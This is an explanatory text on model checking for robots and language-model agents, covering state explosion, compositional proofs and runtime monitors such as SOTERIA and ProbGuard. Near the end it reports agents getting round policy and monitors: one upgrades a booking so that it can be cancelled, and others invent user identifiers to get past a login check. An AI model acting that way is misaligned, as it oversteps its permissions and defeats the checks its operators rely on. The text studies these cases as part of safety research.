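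All of this applies to the conditions in which the data were collected, and *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) notes that the conditions a robot meets in use never match them exactly. Peper and colleagues address this by collecting new data in the new environment and computing how likely it is that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. Wider intervals make this more likely but weaken the safety result. Their theorem uses the worst match over all states, but for practical use they recommend the median, because some states have very little data. The median can be good even if almost half the states match badly, possibly including those just before a collision.

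### People

People are harder to model than cameras because they have plans of their own and react to the machine. For example, if a robot takes three steps to get through a doorway, a person who starts three steps away and walks straight there will collide with it.

| Model of the person | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| May move or stand still at each step | A collision is possible | False alarms |
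| Moves toward the doorway with probability 0.5 at each step | 0.5³ = 0.125 | A precise result from invented odds |
| Fitted to recordings in which half the people walk straight there and half stay put | 0.5 | Fails for people unlike those in the recordings |

In both the second and third models, people move toward the doorway in half of all steps. The results differ because each step in the second model is independent of the last, whereas real people usually keep going once they start toward the doorway. The rule that each human on the 5 by 5 grid steps toward the hole with a 50% chance has the same weakness.

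Letting people in the model behave in any way is the safest choice when a proof succeeds, and it suits rules about the machine's own decisions. For example, engineers can prove that the unmanned aircraft never taxis without permission, whether or not the controller grants it. But they cannot use the same model to prove that the aircraft ever takes off, because the controller may refuse forever. A robot that must stay safe however people move may also be unable to pass anyone in a corridor. Engineers then tend to exclude behaviour they consider unreasonable, such as a driver pressing both pedals, and the proof no longer covers it. Models that allow any movement usually still limit its speed, so one built for people walking does not cover a running child.

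Fixed odds are reasonable for comparing two designs or for testing how much a result depends on the odds, provided the engineer tries several values. Fitted models give more realistic frequencies, but they assign unrecorded behaviour a probability of zero, as with the missing error in the taxiing table. Recordings made before the robot arrived also cannot show how people will react to it, such as whether they will step aside or stand in its way to see what it does.

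Another approach is to model what the person intends. In a later version of their aircraft, Webster and colleagues had the sensor unit report the other pilot's intention as turning left, turning right or unknown. Two aircraft that meet head-on avoid each other if both turn left or both turn right. Webster and colleagues used AJPF to prove that the agent turns the way it believes the other pilot intends to turn, and turns right if it doesn't know. To allow this, they had to weaken the original rule of always turning right. The proof doesn't cover an agent that misreads a dipped wing, or a pilot who changes their mind.

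When recordings show distinct kinds of behaviour, a modeller can make the choice between kinds nondeterministic and use measured probabilities within each, as Watson and colleagues do with lighting. For the doorway, the checker would report a collision probability of 1 for people who walk straight there and 0 for people who stay where they are. The engineer then knows that the robot has to recognise people who are walking to the doorway or wait until the doorway is clear.

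## How the number of states grows and how it is kept down

Adding a second pedestrian or a detector whose errors persist to the model multiplies the number of states. If a robot and two people move around an n by n grid, each can be on any of n² squares, so together they have (n²)³ = n⁶ possible arrangements.

| Model | Arrangements | Time at a million states per second |
|---|---|---|
| Three bodies, 5 by 5 squares | 15,625 | 0.02 seconds |
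| Three bodies, 100 by 100 squares | 10¹² | About 12 days |
| Four bodies, 100 by 100 squares | 10¹⁶ | About 317 years |

A finer grid is more accurate, but halving the side of every square multiplies the arrangements of three bodies by 2⁶ = 64.

Positions are only part of the state. The next table starts from the 5 by 5 grid and adds some ordinary features of a robot's software.

| Part of the state | Possible values | Running total |
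|---|---|---|
| Positions of three bodies | 15,625 | 15,625 |
| A clock that counts from 0 to 59 seconds | 60 | 937,500 |
| Memory for ten yes-or-no beliefs | 1,024 | 960 million |
| A queue of up to three messages of four kinds | 85 | 81.6 billion |
| The property | 3 | 244.8 billion |

The queue can be empty or hold one, two or three messages, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 possible contents. The property adds states because the automaton that tracks it has its own states. For □(too_close → ◇stopped), these record whether the robot has been too close and has not stopped since. Exploring the full total at a million states per second would take almost three days.

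These totals are upper limits, because a checker explores only the states that some run reaches. The model of the robot and the hole has 15,625 possible arrangements, but the version exported to PRISM had 58 states, because every run started from the same squares and the humans could only move toward the hole.

### Searching fewer states or storing them more cheaply

Symbolic model checking, the method behind SMV, describes whole sets of states by logical formulas or compact diagrams. On the 100 by 100 grid, the formula "the robot is in the left half" covers 5 × 10¹¹ arrangements. The checker starts with a formula for the initial states, computes a formula for all states reachable in one more step, and repeats this until no new states appear, so the search is exhaustive. But the formulas can become as unwieldy as the list of states they replace, especially if many variables depend on each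 other in irregular ways.

Partial-order reduction saves work when the order of some steps makes no difference. Suppose ten robots in separate rooms each take one step. They can do so in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. The checker needs to follow only one order, with 11 states. The check is still exhaustive if the steps are independent and the property does not depend on their order. The saving is much smaller for robots that share a corridor or a radio channel.

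Symmetry reduction treats two states as one if they differ only by a swap of identical components. With three identical robots on the large grid, it cuts the number of arrangements by a factor of almost 3! = 6, so the search takes about two days instead of 12. *VeriNC* (2026) applies the idea to interchangeable nodes in computer networks. The search remains exhaustive if swapping the components also leaves the set of starting states and the property unchanged. The two humans near the hole follow the same rule, but they start on different squares and only one of them can fall, so a checker that treated them as interchangeable could give a wrong answer.

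Bounded search explores every run up to a fixed number of steps, K, so it misses any error that first occurs after step K. This doesn't matter if the mission itself must end within K steps, as with the drone that had to land by then. Otherwise the engineer has to show that every reachable state can be reached within K steps of the start, which is often hard.

Lossy storage, such as the bit-state hashing that Spin used on the Earth Observer 1 model, saves memory, but the search may miss some states. Storing 2.5 billion states at 100 bytes each would take 250 GB. Suppose the checker instead marks three bits per state in a 10 GB table. By the end of the search, about 9% of the bits are marked. The checker wrongly skips a new state if all three of its bits are already marked, and at that point the probability of this is about 0.09³, or a little under one in a thousand.

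Statistical model checking simulates many random runs and estimates how often the property holds, instead of exploring every state. About 18,000 independent runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many states the model has. *AS2FM* (2025) recommends this method for robots built on ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software, because exhaustive checking takes so many resources. But 18,000 runs will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million runs. The method also needs a probability for every choice, so someone has to decide how to resolve any nondeterministic ones.

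### Why real code is slow to check

Program model checking also spends a long time on each state. The state of a Java program includes all its objects and the point that each thread has reached. The checker has to save all this, compare it with earlier states and restore it whenever it goes back to try another branch. To reach the next state, AJPF has to run the agent's program, which reads percepts, updates beliefs, chooses a plan and carries out a step. Each of these takes many Java instructions, and the checker's own virtual machine interprets every one.

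Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, describe Java PathFinder as relatively slow and AJPF as at least ten times slower than that. Spin explored about 14,000 states per second of the Earth Observer 1 model on one processor, while AJPF took 0.39 seconds per state in one of the cruise control checks. At that speed, AJPF would take 1.7 hours to check the 15,625 arrangements on the small grid and about 12,000 years to check the 10¹² on the large grid. The speeds of Spin and AJPF are only roughly comparable because one AJPF step covers more of a program's work than one Spin step.

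### Removing variables from a model

Symbolic search, partial-order reduction and symmetry preserve all the information that matters to the property being checked, but they often leave too many states. *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that lossless abstractions typically reduce the number of states by a factor of ten at most. To get larger reductions, Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, built a tool that deliberately discards information.

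The user chooses which variables to remove. The tool works out which values each variable might have at each point in an agent's program, then replaces every step that uses the variable with one version for each of these values. If the list of values includes all those that can occur, the new model is an over-approximation. The tool can also produce an under-approximation, which has only behaviour that the original allows, so any error found in it is also in the original. The tool edits the agents' programs directly, so it never has to list the states of the full model.

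Jamroga and Kim tested the tool on a model of a postal election with three candidates. The property to check was that the authority never receives more ballots than it has sent out, and never sends out more than there are voters. They removed each voter's memory of how they had voted and whether they had signed, and information about how the voting papers were delivered. They then checked both versions with UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata.

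| Voters | Full model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,891 states, 0.1 s | 838 states, 0.1 s |
| 4 | 230,000 states, 0.9 s | 5,937 states, 0.1 s |
| 5 | 5.1 million states, 25 s | 42,100 states, 0.6 s |
| 6 | Out of memory | 290,000 states, 5 s |
| 7 | Out of memory | 2 million states, 33 s |
| 8 | Out of memory | 14 million states, 357 s |

With five voters, the reduced model has less than 1% of the full model's states, but it still grows exponentially. Each additional voter multiplies the number of states by about 21 in the full model and about 7 in the reduced model, so the reduction allows only three more voters. More memory would not help much either, since the full model would need about 21 times as much for each new voter.

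In a second test, a ring of learning programs shared their results while an attacker impersonated one of them. With five agents, the full model had 21 million states and took 123 seconds, while the reduced model had 150,000 states and took 1.2 seconds. The full model ran out of memory at six agents and the reduced one at eight.

The reduction in states depends on the user's choice of variables. The number of ballots does not depend on whom a voter chose, so the model can omit that choice. Removing a robot's battery level would also reduce the number of states, but the checker would then report runs in which the robot keeps driving on an empty battery.

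Recent robot models run into the same limits. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) describes a model with 434,615 states and 2,151,259 transitions, in which several robots find paths across a grid while avoiding obstacles and each other. With longer paths or more robots, the checker ran out of memory. Much of the problem came from storing each robot's whole planned path in the state, since a path on a 100 by 100 grid can contain up to 10,000 squares. A different routing algorithm or data structure could reduce it, so the limit comes partly from how the modellers wrote the model.

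### Checking components separately

The number of states multiplies when components run together, so checking them separately can leave far fewer states to check. Three components with 1,000 states each can have a billion states together, but only 3,000 if the checker takes them one at a time. Engineers can also use a different verification method for each component. For the simulated Curiosity rover, *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) uses AJPF for the agent, the program verifier Dafny for the agent's interface, and a CSP model for the software that carries out its actions.

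No component works correctly whatever the others do, so each check has to assume something about them. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the engineer writes a contract for each component. The contract states that if an assumption A holds for the component's inputs, a guarantee G will hold for its outputs. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, give rules for combining contracts. If the output of component 1 is the input of component 2, then

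from A₁ → ◇G₁, G₁ → A₂ and A₂ → ◇G₂, conclude A₁ → ◇G₂

The middle condition, G₁ → A₂, connects the two checks. It requires component 1 to guarantee everything that component 2 assumes.

Contracts that depend on each other can lead to false conclusions. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway and each guarantees that it will drive through after the other. Both keep their contracts if they wait forever, so it would be wrong to conclude that either gets through. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore exclude circular dependencies between contracts. This restriction matters for robots because they work in a closed loop. The researchers do derive a rule for loops, but it assumes that every component finishes and produces a correct result for each input.

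### A platoon of vehicles

Kamali and colleagues divided up the verification of a vehicle platoon, a line of vehicles that automatically follow a lead vehicle driven by a person. They considered how another vehicle joins the line in front of an existing member.

1. The new vehicle asks the leader for permission.
2. The leader tells X to drop back and make a gap.
3. When X reports that the gap is ready, the leader sends its agreement.
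4. The new vehicle's driver changes lane by hand.
5. The vehicle switches on automatic speed control and, once it is close enough to the vehicle ahead, automatic steering.
6. It reports to the leader, which tells X to close the gap.

A BDI agent in each vehicle makes these decisions. AJPF can check one agent but is too slow for the whole platoon, and it cannot express deadlines. UPPAAL can model deadlines and several vehicles, but not beliefs and goals. Kamali and colleagues therefore used AJPF to check the real agent code in a simplified environment, and UPPAAL to check the whole platoon with simplified agents.

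One of the properties for AJPF was

□(**G** join ∧ ¬**B** agreement) → □¬**A** change_lane

which means that if the vehicle always has the goal of joining but never believes the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lane. The formula does not directly cover a vehicle that changes lane first and receives the agreement later. Kamali and colleagues also print a stronger version that forbids the lane change until the agreement arrives. The weaker one is sufficient if the modelled leader can always withhold its agreement. An agent that moved too early could not know whether the agreement was still coming, so it would also move in a run where the agreement never came, and AJPF would report that run. If the modelled leader always agreed in the end, the formula would hold vacuously. Another property in the paper explicitly assumes that the agreement eventually arrives, which suggests that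 the environment can withhold it.

Trying every combination of percepts and messages was infeasible, so the environment produced only combinations that could plausibly occur. The check then took about 20 minutes, although the paper's conclusion gives 12 hours for some properties. In a preprint with the same title, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) reported 12 hours for the agent check.

The agent model used in UPPAAL contained only what other components can observe. To produce it, AJPF first generated a model of the agent's behaviour, and an algorithm then removed internal beliefs and intentions and merged states that had become equivalent.

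| Stage | States |
|---|---|
| Model generated by AJPF | 1,396 |
| After removing 650 states with no visible inputs or outputs and merging duplicates | 174 |
| After merging states that lead to matching states | 89 |
| After repeating these reductions until the number stopped falling | 34 |
| After adapting the result to UPPAAL by hand | 29 |

A timed version of the model allows 5 to 15 seconds each for making a gap and closing up, and 15 to 25 seconds for changing lane. UPPAAL checked a leader and three other vehicles in under 3 seconds. It proved that whenever a vehicle has the leader's agreement to join in front of another, the vehicle behind has already made the gap. It also proved that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50. The listed durations for joining add up to only 30 to 70 seconds, so the model presumably includes other delays, such as those for messages.

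The check was fast partly because the leader handles only one request at a time. This rule is there for safety, since a vehicle leaving while another joins could open too large a gap or cause a crash. It also means the checker does not have to explore all the ways two manoeuvres could overlap.

### How the platoon proofs fit together

Let V₁ and V₂ be two vehicles and their surroundings, A₁ and A₂ their agents, and C the communication between them. A prime marks a simplified version, ‖ means "running together with", and ⊨ means "satisfies". Kamali and colleagues argue that if

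V₁′ ‖ A₁ ‖ C′ ⊨ φ_a

V₂′ ‖ A₂ ‖ C′ ⊨ φ_a

V₁ ‖ A₁′ ‖ C ‖ A₂′ ‖ V₂ ⊨ φ_t

then the complete system V₁ ‖ A₁ ‖ C ‖ A₂ ‖ V₂ satisfies both the agent properties φ_a and the timing properties φ_t. For the platoon, this means that no vehicle starts to change lane before there is a gap for it.

The argument holds only if each agent property concerns a single agent and no formula combines beliefs with deadlines, as in "the agent believes within five seconds that it has joined". It also assumes that the agents' reasoning takes no time. The simplified surroundings V′ and C′ must be over-approximations, and the timing of the simplified agents A′ must match that of the real agents.

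Verification could miss an error where the simplified agent differs from the real one. Dennis explains that the simpler automaton leaves out some edge cases, such as an agreement that the vehicle never requested. In the printed agent program, the plan for changing lane requires a belief that the leader has agreed but does not check that the vehicle asked. If a stray or outdated agreement reaches a vehicle that wants to join, the agent changes lane. This satisfies the property checked by AJPF, because the agent believes it has permission. The UPPAAL proof does not cover this case, because in that model an agreement arrives only after the vehicle has requested it and the gap is complete. The vehicle could therefore change lane when there is no gap, even though both component proofs are correct.

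The simplified environment hid an error. In the first version, every command to change lane led to a percept that the vehicle had changed lane. AJPF therefore never explored a failed lane change, and nobody noticed that the agent had no plans for one. The team discovered this in a driving simulator and corrected both the environment and the agent. Removing time limits from a model produces an over-approximation, but the team had also left out failed lane changes, which can happen, so the argument for combining the proofs did not apply.

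Neither model includes lost or delayed messages. Kamali and colleagues wanted the agent to keep the platoon safe during short delays and dissolve it after long ones, but AJPF could no longer verify any property once they added these two procedures, so they left both out of the verified code.

The UPPAAL model also records the gap only as a yes-or-no value. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) adds a model of the road space each vehicle needs to operate safely.

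### A rescue rover with two agents

Dennis describes a rover that searches a disaster area for injured people. A camera detects obstacles, and an infrared sensor finds warm places where someone may be trapped. The goal agent chooses where to go, a route planner proposes routes, and the plan agent picks one or asks for a recharge. One requirement for the whole system is that when the rover needs to recharge, it takes action to reach its charger. Dennis breaks this requirement down into properties of the components.

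| Component | Property | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Plan agent | If it believes the battery is low and the goal is not the charger, it asks the goal agent for a recharge | AJPF |
| Goal agent | If it believes the rover needs to recharge, it makes the charger the target | AJPF |
| Route planner | The target is a waypoint in every route it proposes | Event-B |
| Plan agent | If it believes the charger is the goal and it has a route there, it orders the rover to follow the route | AJPF |

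Event-B is a notation for describing a system as a set of events and proving that each event preserves certain facts. Such a proof does not list states, so it can cover a route planner on maps of any size. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes an inspection rover with 28 formal requirements. Luckcuck and colleagues report that in earlier work on such a rover, a model checker could not verify the planner's requirements on grids larger than 4 by 4. An Event-B proof established them for grids of every size, but only for a simpler model of the planner.

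For the rescue rover, the combined result is that if every proposed route is too long for the battery, the rover will eventually have a route that includes the charger, unless no such route exists. The printed formula ends with the condition that the set of routes is *not* empty, but the explanation in words requires it to be empty. This is probably a misprint, but any route at all would satisfy the formula as printed.

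The contracts leave several gaps. The goal agent's contract covers all possible positions and requires the agent to choose the hottest one when no recharge is necessary, but Dennis acknowledges that AJPF checked this only for specific positions written into the environment. An agent that compared only the first two readings could pass a check with two positions and then choose wrongly among three if the third was the hottest.

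A route that includes the charger may also be unusable, for instance because it jumps between squares that are far apart. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (2020) rules out such routes for a similar rover by requiring that the squares of each plan can be ordered so that each is next to the one before.

Another problem is that the rule for combining the contracts assumes that only the variables a component updates change while it works. The planner does not update the battery level, so in the proof the level stays constant while the planner searches. A real battery drains during that time, and a route that was short enough when planning began may be too long by the time planning ends. Since the contracts use ◇, they put no limit on how long the search takes.

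### When a contract and its check differ

Luckcuck and colleagues applied their rules to a simulated rover that inspects 12 points in a nuclear waste store. They accept different kinds of evidence for different components, and they link each contract to its evidence informally.

| Component | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Reports a single position | Review of the code |
| Navigation | Reports arrival exactly when the rover is where the agent sent it | 47 simulated drives |
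| Agent | Inspects each point, and returns to the exit if radiation is high | AJPF |
| Radiation sensor | Classifies each reading as green, orange or red | Proof by hand |

The navigation contract assumes exact positions, but the rover stopped an average of 21.4 cm from its goal, and 43 cm away in the worst run. Luckcuck and colleagues accept this error because they set a tolerance of 25 cm in each of the two directions. That allows at most about 35 cm along the diagonal, so the worst run exceeded it.

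Translating the agent's contract for AJPF caused a different problem. The command "inspect" does not specify which point to inspect, so the translated property required only that the agent eventually inspect something after arriving. An agent could skip point 4 and still satisfy the property by inspecting point 5. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore also checked that the agent believed it had inspected every point.

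Two guarantees in the printed contract can also conflict. One requires the command "inspect" whenever the rover is at a point it has not inspected. The other requires the command to return to the exit whenever the radiation status is orange or red. If the rover reaches a new point while the status is red, the contract requires both commands at once, which no agent can give. The property that AJPF checked avoids this conflict because it requires an inspection only when there is no danger. The agent therefore passed its check, but the combined argument relies on a contract that the agent cannot always meet. Before the contracts are combined, a solver could find such conflicts by testing whether every permitted input has at least one output that satisfies all the guarantees.

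## Agents driven by language models

Some robots now take instructions in ordinary language. A language model (a very large neural network that continues a text one word or word fragment at a time) receives the instruction, a list of the actions the robot can take, and a record of what has happened so far. It writes the next action or a whole plan, other software carries this out, and the results go into the record.

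No checker can exhaustively explore a planner driven by a language model. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible input texts of 1,000 fragments. The inspection robot's safety agent needed only one percept because its rule used nothing else. But any phrase in the input can change what a language model does, so any short list of percepts may omit something that matters.

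There is also no compact rule for getting from one state to the next. The closed-loop proofs described earlier covered neural networks with up to 128 hidden neurons, while language models have billions of weights. In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) considers exhaustive verification of language models computationally infeasible. Finally, the agent's state includes the whole record. If each action can have ten results, 20 actions can produce 10²⁰ different records, and the agent may act differently after each one, even if the robot's position and sensor readings are the same.

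Researchers check the plan the language model writes, put a program between the language model and its actions, or learn a small statistical model of how the agent behaves.

### Translating the plan and the instruction

In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) check the missions of a farm robot that drives between trees and takes sensor readings. A farm worker types an instruction, and the system processes it in four steps.

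1. Claude Sonnet 4 writes the mission in a fixed format, which a converter turns into Promela.
2. A second copy of Claude Sonnet 4, which does not see the mission, writes a temporal formula from the same instruction.
3. If the mission and the formula contain the same number of tasks, a program called Spot generates example runs that satisfy the formula. GPT-5 judges whether these runs match the instruction.
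4. Spin checks the mission against the formula.

When a step fails, the system sends an error message to one of the two writers and tries again, up to ten times per mission. In one example, the robot has to drive to the northernmost tree and measure the temperature. Below 30 °C it should measure CO₂, and otherwise it should take a thermal picture. With X for "at the next moment", the formula is

drive_north ∧ X(read_temp ∧ X((temp < 30 ∧ X read_CO₂) ∨ (temp ≥ 30 ∧ X thermal_picture)))

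Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried 14 missions five times each. A trial succeeded if the three language models agreed, Spin found no violation, and the mission matched what the user wanted. They counted a conflict whenever GPT-5 rejected the example runs or Spin found a violation.

| Instructions | Successful trials | Conflicts | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, such as "below 30 °C" | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
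| Implicit, such as "low" | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| From farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The table does not show how often a wrong mission passed every check, which is the most serious error. This may have happened at least once. One mission failed in three trials but produced only two conflicts, so in the other failed trial either the two writers never agreed on the number of tasks or Spin approved a mission that the user did not want.

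Spin compares two translations of the same sentence, so it finds no violation if both contain the same misunderstanding. A shared misunderstanding is more likely when copies of one language model write both translations. Zuzuárregui and Carpin give the example "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading per tree, two per tree, or two readings taken between the trees. GPT-5 caught a misinterpretation in that case. But the attempts repeat until the translations agree, which can happen when both contain the same mistake.

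The check covers the order of the robot's actions but not where they take it. One farmer asked the robot to plant a row 300 feet long in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. The language model had the field's dimensions, but the mission sent the robot over the boundary. What appears to be the same mission counted as a success in all five trials in the table, because the mission and the formula both matched the instruction. "The robot stays inside the field until it finishes" is easy to write in temporal logic, but checking it requires a model of the field and of the robot's movement. All the trials took place in simulation.

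### When the translation is wrong

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, measured how often such translations lead to a wrong verdict. They used PlanBench, a collection of planning problems with plans whose validity is known. A language model received each problem and its plan in ordinary language and wrote a finite model and a formula for the checker NuSMV. The finite model has a yes-or-no variable for each fact and a counter that steps through the plan's actions, and the formula is ◇goal. For comparison, the researchers also asked the language models directly whether each plan was valid.

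| Method | No verdict | Correct verdicts, when there was one | Accepted plans that were invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0% | 80.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5, with NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 0% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

About 41% of the plans that NuSMV accepted from GPT-4o's translations were invalid, although NuSMV presumably worked correctly. With GPT-5, most errors were valid plans that NuSMV rejected. Both language models did better without the checker, and GPT-5 took only a third of the time.

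Ramani and colleagues argue that a checker's verdict has the advantage of a formal guarantee. However, the guarantee covers only the translated model, and they found that some of GPT-5's models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan. An engineer can also read, correct and reuse a translation, though nobody did so in this experiment.

A verdict can also be right when the translation is wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a standard planning language. The translations had valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but described the right problem in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model described the right problem in 34.2%. Newer language models very likely do better than GPT-4o, as GPT-5 did on PlanBench, but valid syntax remains poor evidence that a translation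 is correct.

### How long the checked plans are

Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. They found no study that demonstrates model checking on tasks with hundreds of actions, such as long programming jobs. Their literature search ended in May 2026, and when they repeated it in September they found ten earlier studies it had missed, which makes this finding less certain.

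State explosion explains only part of the limit they attribute to it. A plan of 300 fixed actions with fixed results has only 301 states, which is trivial for Spin. The number explodes when results vary. If each of 30 actions can succeed or fail and the model stores every result, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations, which is still within the range of the larger searches described earlier.

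The difficulty with the farm robot was writing the model. Longer missions led to more syntax errors, such as mismatched parentheses, and missions with more than 20 tasks reached the limit on how much text the language model could handle at once. Dantas and colleagues also describe AgentProof, a tool that checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. It works on workflows that a programmer fixed in advance, whereas most agents decide what to do next as results come in.

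### A program that blocks forbidden actions

A checked plan helps only if the agent follows it. An engineer can instead let the language model propose any action and have an ordinary program decide which proposals to carry out, much as the inspection robot's safety agent overrides its route planner. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines such a program with checked plans. Its results come from agents that use software tools to change airline bookings, process retail orders and edit files, not from robots.

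A language model first turns the company's written policy into formal rules, which people then correct. One rule is that an agent may cancel a reservation only if nobody has flown any part of it:

for every call cancel(r), there is an earlier call check_not_flown(r) that returned "true"

The language model then writes a plan as a small state machine, with conditions that decide which branch to take. The program verifier Dafny checks whether every path through the plan obeys the rules, whether every tool call has allowed inputs, and whether the plan can get stuck. In one example, a plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked less than 24 hours ago. Dafny rejects this plan because no path checks for flown segments. The language model can try up to eight more times to repair a faulty plan.

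While the agent works, a monitor keeps a list of its tool calls. When the language model proposes a call, the monitor checks whether the list would still obey the rules with that call added, and blocks the call if it would not. If the list obeyed the rules before, it therefore still obeys them afterwards. This holds for any language model and for runs of any length, so there is no need to explore the texts the model might write. Rules that depend on a call's result are an exception, because the monitor can test them only after the call has run.

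Blocking cannot enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, such as reading a file back after writing it. Soteria checks these rules against the plan in advance and against the list of calls at the end of the task.

He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four language models, and the agents never broke a rule. The table gives the results for the strongest of the four, Claude Opus 4.6.

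| Tasks | Completed without Soteria | Completed without Soteria and without breaking a rule | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 airline tasks | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| 114 retail tasks | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| 43 file and terminal tasks | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

He and colleagues counted violations with the same rules that the monitor enforces, so the absence of violations shows that the monitor works, but not that the rules express the policy. In one test without Soteria, an agent upgraded a customer to business class because business reservations can be cancelled, and then cancelled the reservation. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but their two formal rules on cancellation would allow it if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and confirmed that nobody had flown.

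The gain in completed tasks is more informative, since the benchmarks judge completion separately. Without Soteria, agents often failed because they collected all the necessary information and then handed the customer to a human. With Soteria, the plan told them which action to take. He and colleagues conclude that safety does not have to reduce usefulness, but on the file and terminal tasks Opus completed 18.6% with Soteria and 30.2% without it.

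Checking the plans did little by itself to prevent violations, partly because the agents did not always follow their plans. On the airline tasks, it reduced the number of violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4 mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Only the monitor brought the number to zero. The plans were small, with a median of eight states, so they do not extend the range that Dantas and colleagues found.

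Soteria made the airline and retail tasks 1.7 to 6.7 times as expensive, because the language model writes a new plan each time the customer replies. On the file and terminal tasks, which need only one plan, an agent with Soteria cost less than one without it. Median planning time per reply was 0.4 to 2.7 seconds, depending on the language model, and the slowest cases took about 8 seconds. This is fast enough for a robot to plan a delivery but too slow for it to avoid a collision.

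### What would change on a robot

The proofs about Soteria's plans assume that each tool does what its contract specifies. For a booking system, the contract might require that a cancelled reservation have the status "cancelled", which the monitor can confirm by reading the database. For a robot, the contract of "close gripper" might require that the robot be holding the cup afterwards. The contracts then serve as the environment model, and the monitor can check them only through sensors, which can be wrong.

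When a result contradicts its contract, Soteria stops the task. Stopping is usually harmless in a booking system, but a robot that stops while carrying a hot pan may create a new danger. Soteria also accepts only plans without loops, which excludes instructions such as "keep patrolling until someone calls you".

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) addresses rules that depend on unreliable detectors. Its method computes an upper limit on the probability of a violation without assuming that the detectors' errors are independent. The researchers tested it on agents that use software tools, but the persistent camera errors described earlier pose the same problem.

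Blocking can also leave an agent unable to do its job. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle customer transactions, in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they looked for other unsafe routes, for example by inventing user identifiers to get past a login check.

### Markov models learned from behaviour

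A monitor that blocks single actions may react too late. A household robot can turn on the stove, leave the kitchen to fetch a parcel and start another task, each of which is harmless alone. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates from past behaviour how likely the robot is to reach a dangerous state.

To use ProbGuard, engineers first choose predicates, such as "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the robot has been away too long". ProbGuard then records runs of the agent, counts how often it moves from each combination of true and false predicates to another, and turns the counts into a Markov chain. In the published example, the stove was off with the robot in the kitchen 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, so the probability of that transition is 31/184 = 0.168. PRISM calculates the probability that the agent stays safe from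 its current state. If that probability falls below a chosen limit, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's text.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini as the planner.

| Response | Limit on the probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
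| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the robot at the strict limit made it safe mainly by preventing it from doing its work. Warnings were a better compromise, but the language model could ignore them, and one run in seven was still unsafe.

They also tested the method on Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. With a limit of 0.3, the method raised no false alarms on safe drives, but it warned of the crash only 0.34 seconds ahead in one collision scenario and 12.57 seconds ahead in another. A limit of 0.5 gave earlier warnings of collisions but raised the false alarm rate to 75%.

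AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process of the agent's behaviour while the agent runs. The developer defines the states and actions, and the program updates the model after each step and regularly passes it to the model checker Storm. Koohestani demonstrates it on an agent that repairs software. Storm can calculate, for example, the highest probability that the agent never writes a repair, so that an operator can stop the agent before it wastes more money. The paper shows that the method can run but does not measure how accurate the predictions are.

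### Why these models cover only familiar behaviour

Koohestani acknowledges that this kind of monitoring cannot prove anything about paths the agent has not taken. A model built from the counts alone treats a transition that never occurred as impossible, like the missing error in the taxiing table. For the household tasks, ProbGuard avoids this by adding one to the count of every transition that the engineers consider possible. If the agent has visited a state 30 times and the state has four possible successors, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3%. After 300 visits, it would get 1/304, or about 0.3%. These probabilities come from the formula, not from any observation of the transition. The model still omits any danger for which nobody chose a predicate.

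A Markov chain also assumes that the next step depends only on the current state, while a language model responds to the whole record of the run, including its instructions. Suppose a robot always returns to the stove if its instructions mention a timer and never returns otherwise. If half of the recorded runs mention a timer, the learned model gives a 50% chance of returning in every run, although the true chance is either 0% or 100%. More recordings would not correct this. The engineers would have to notice that the timer matters and add a predicate for it.

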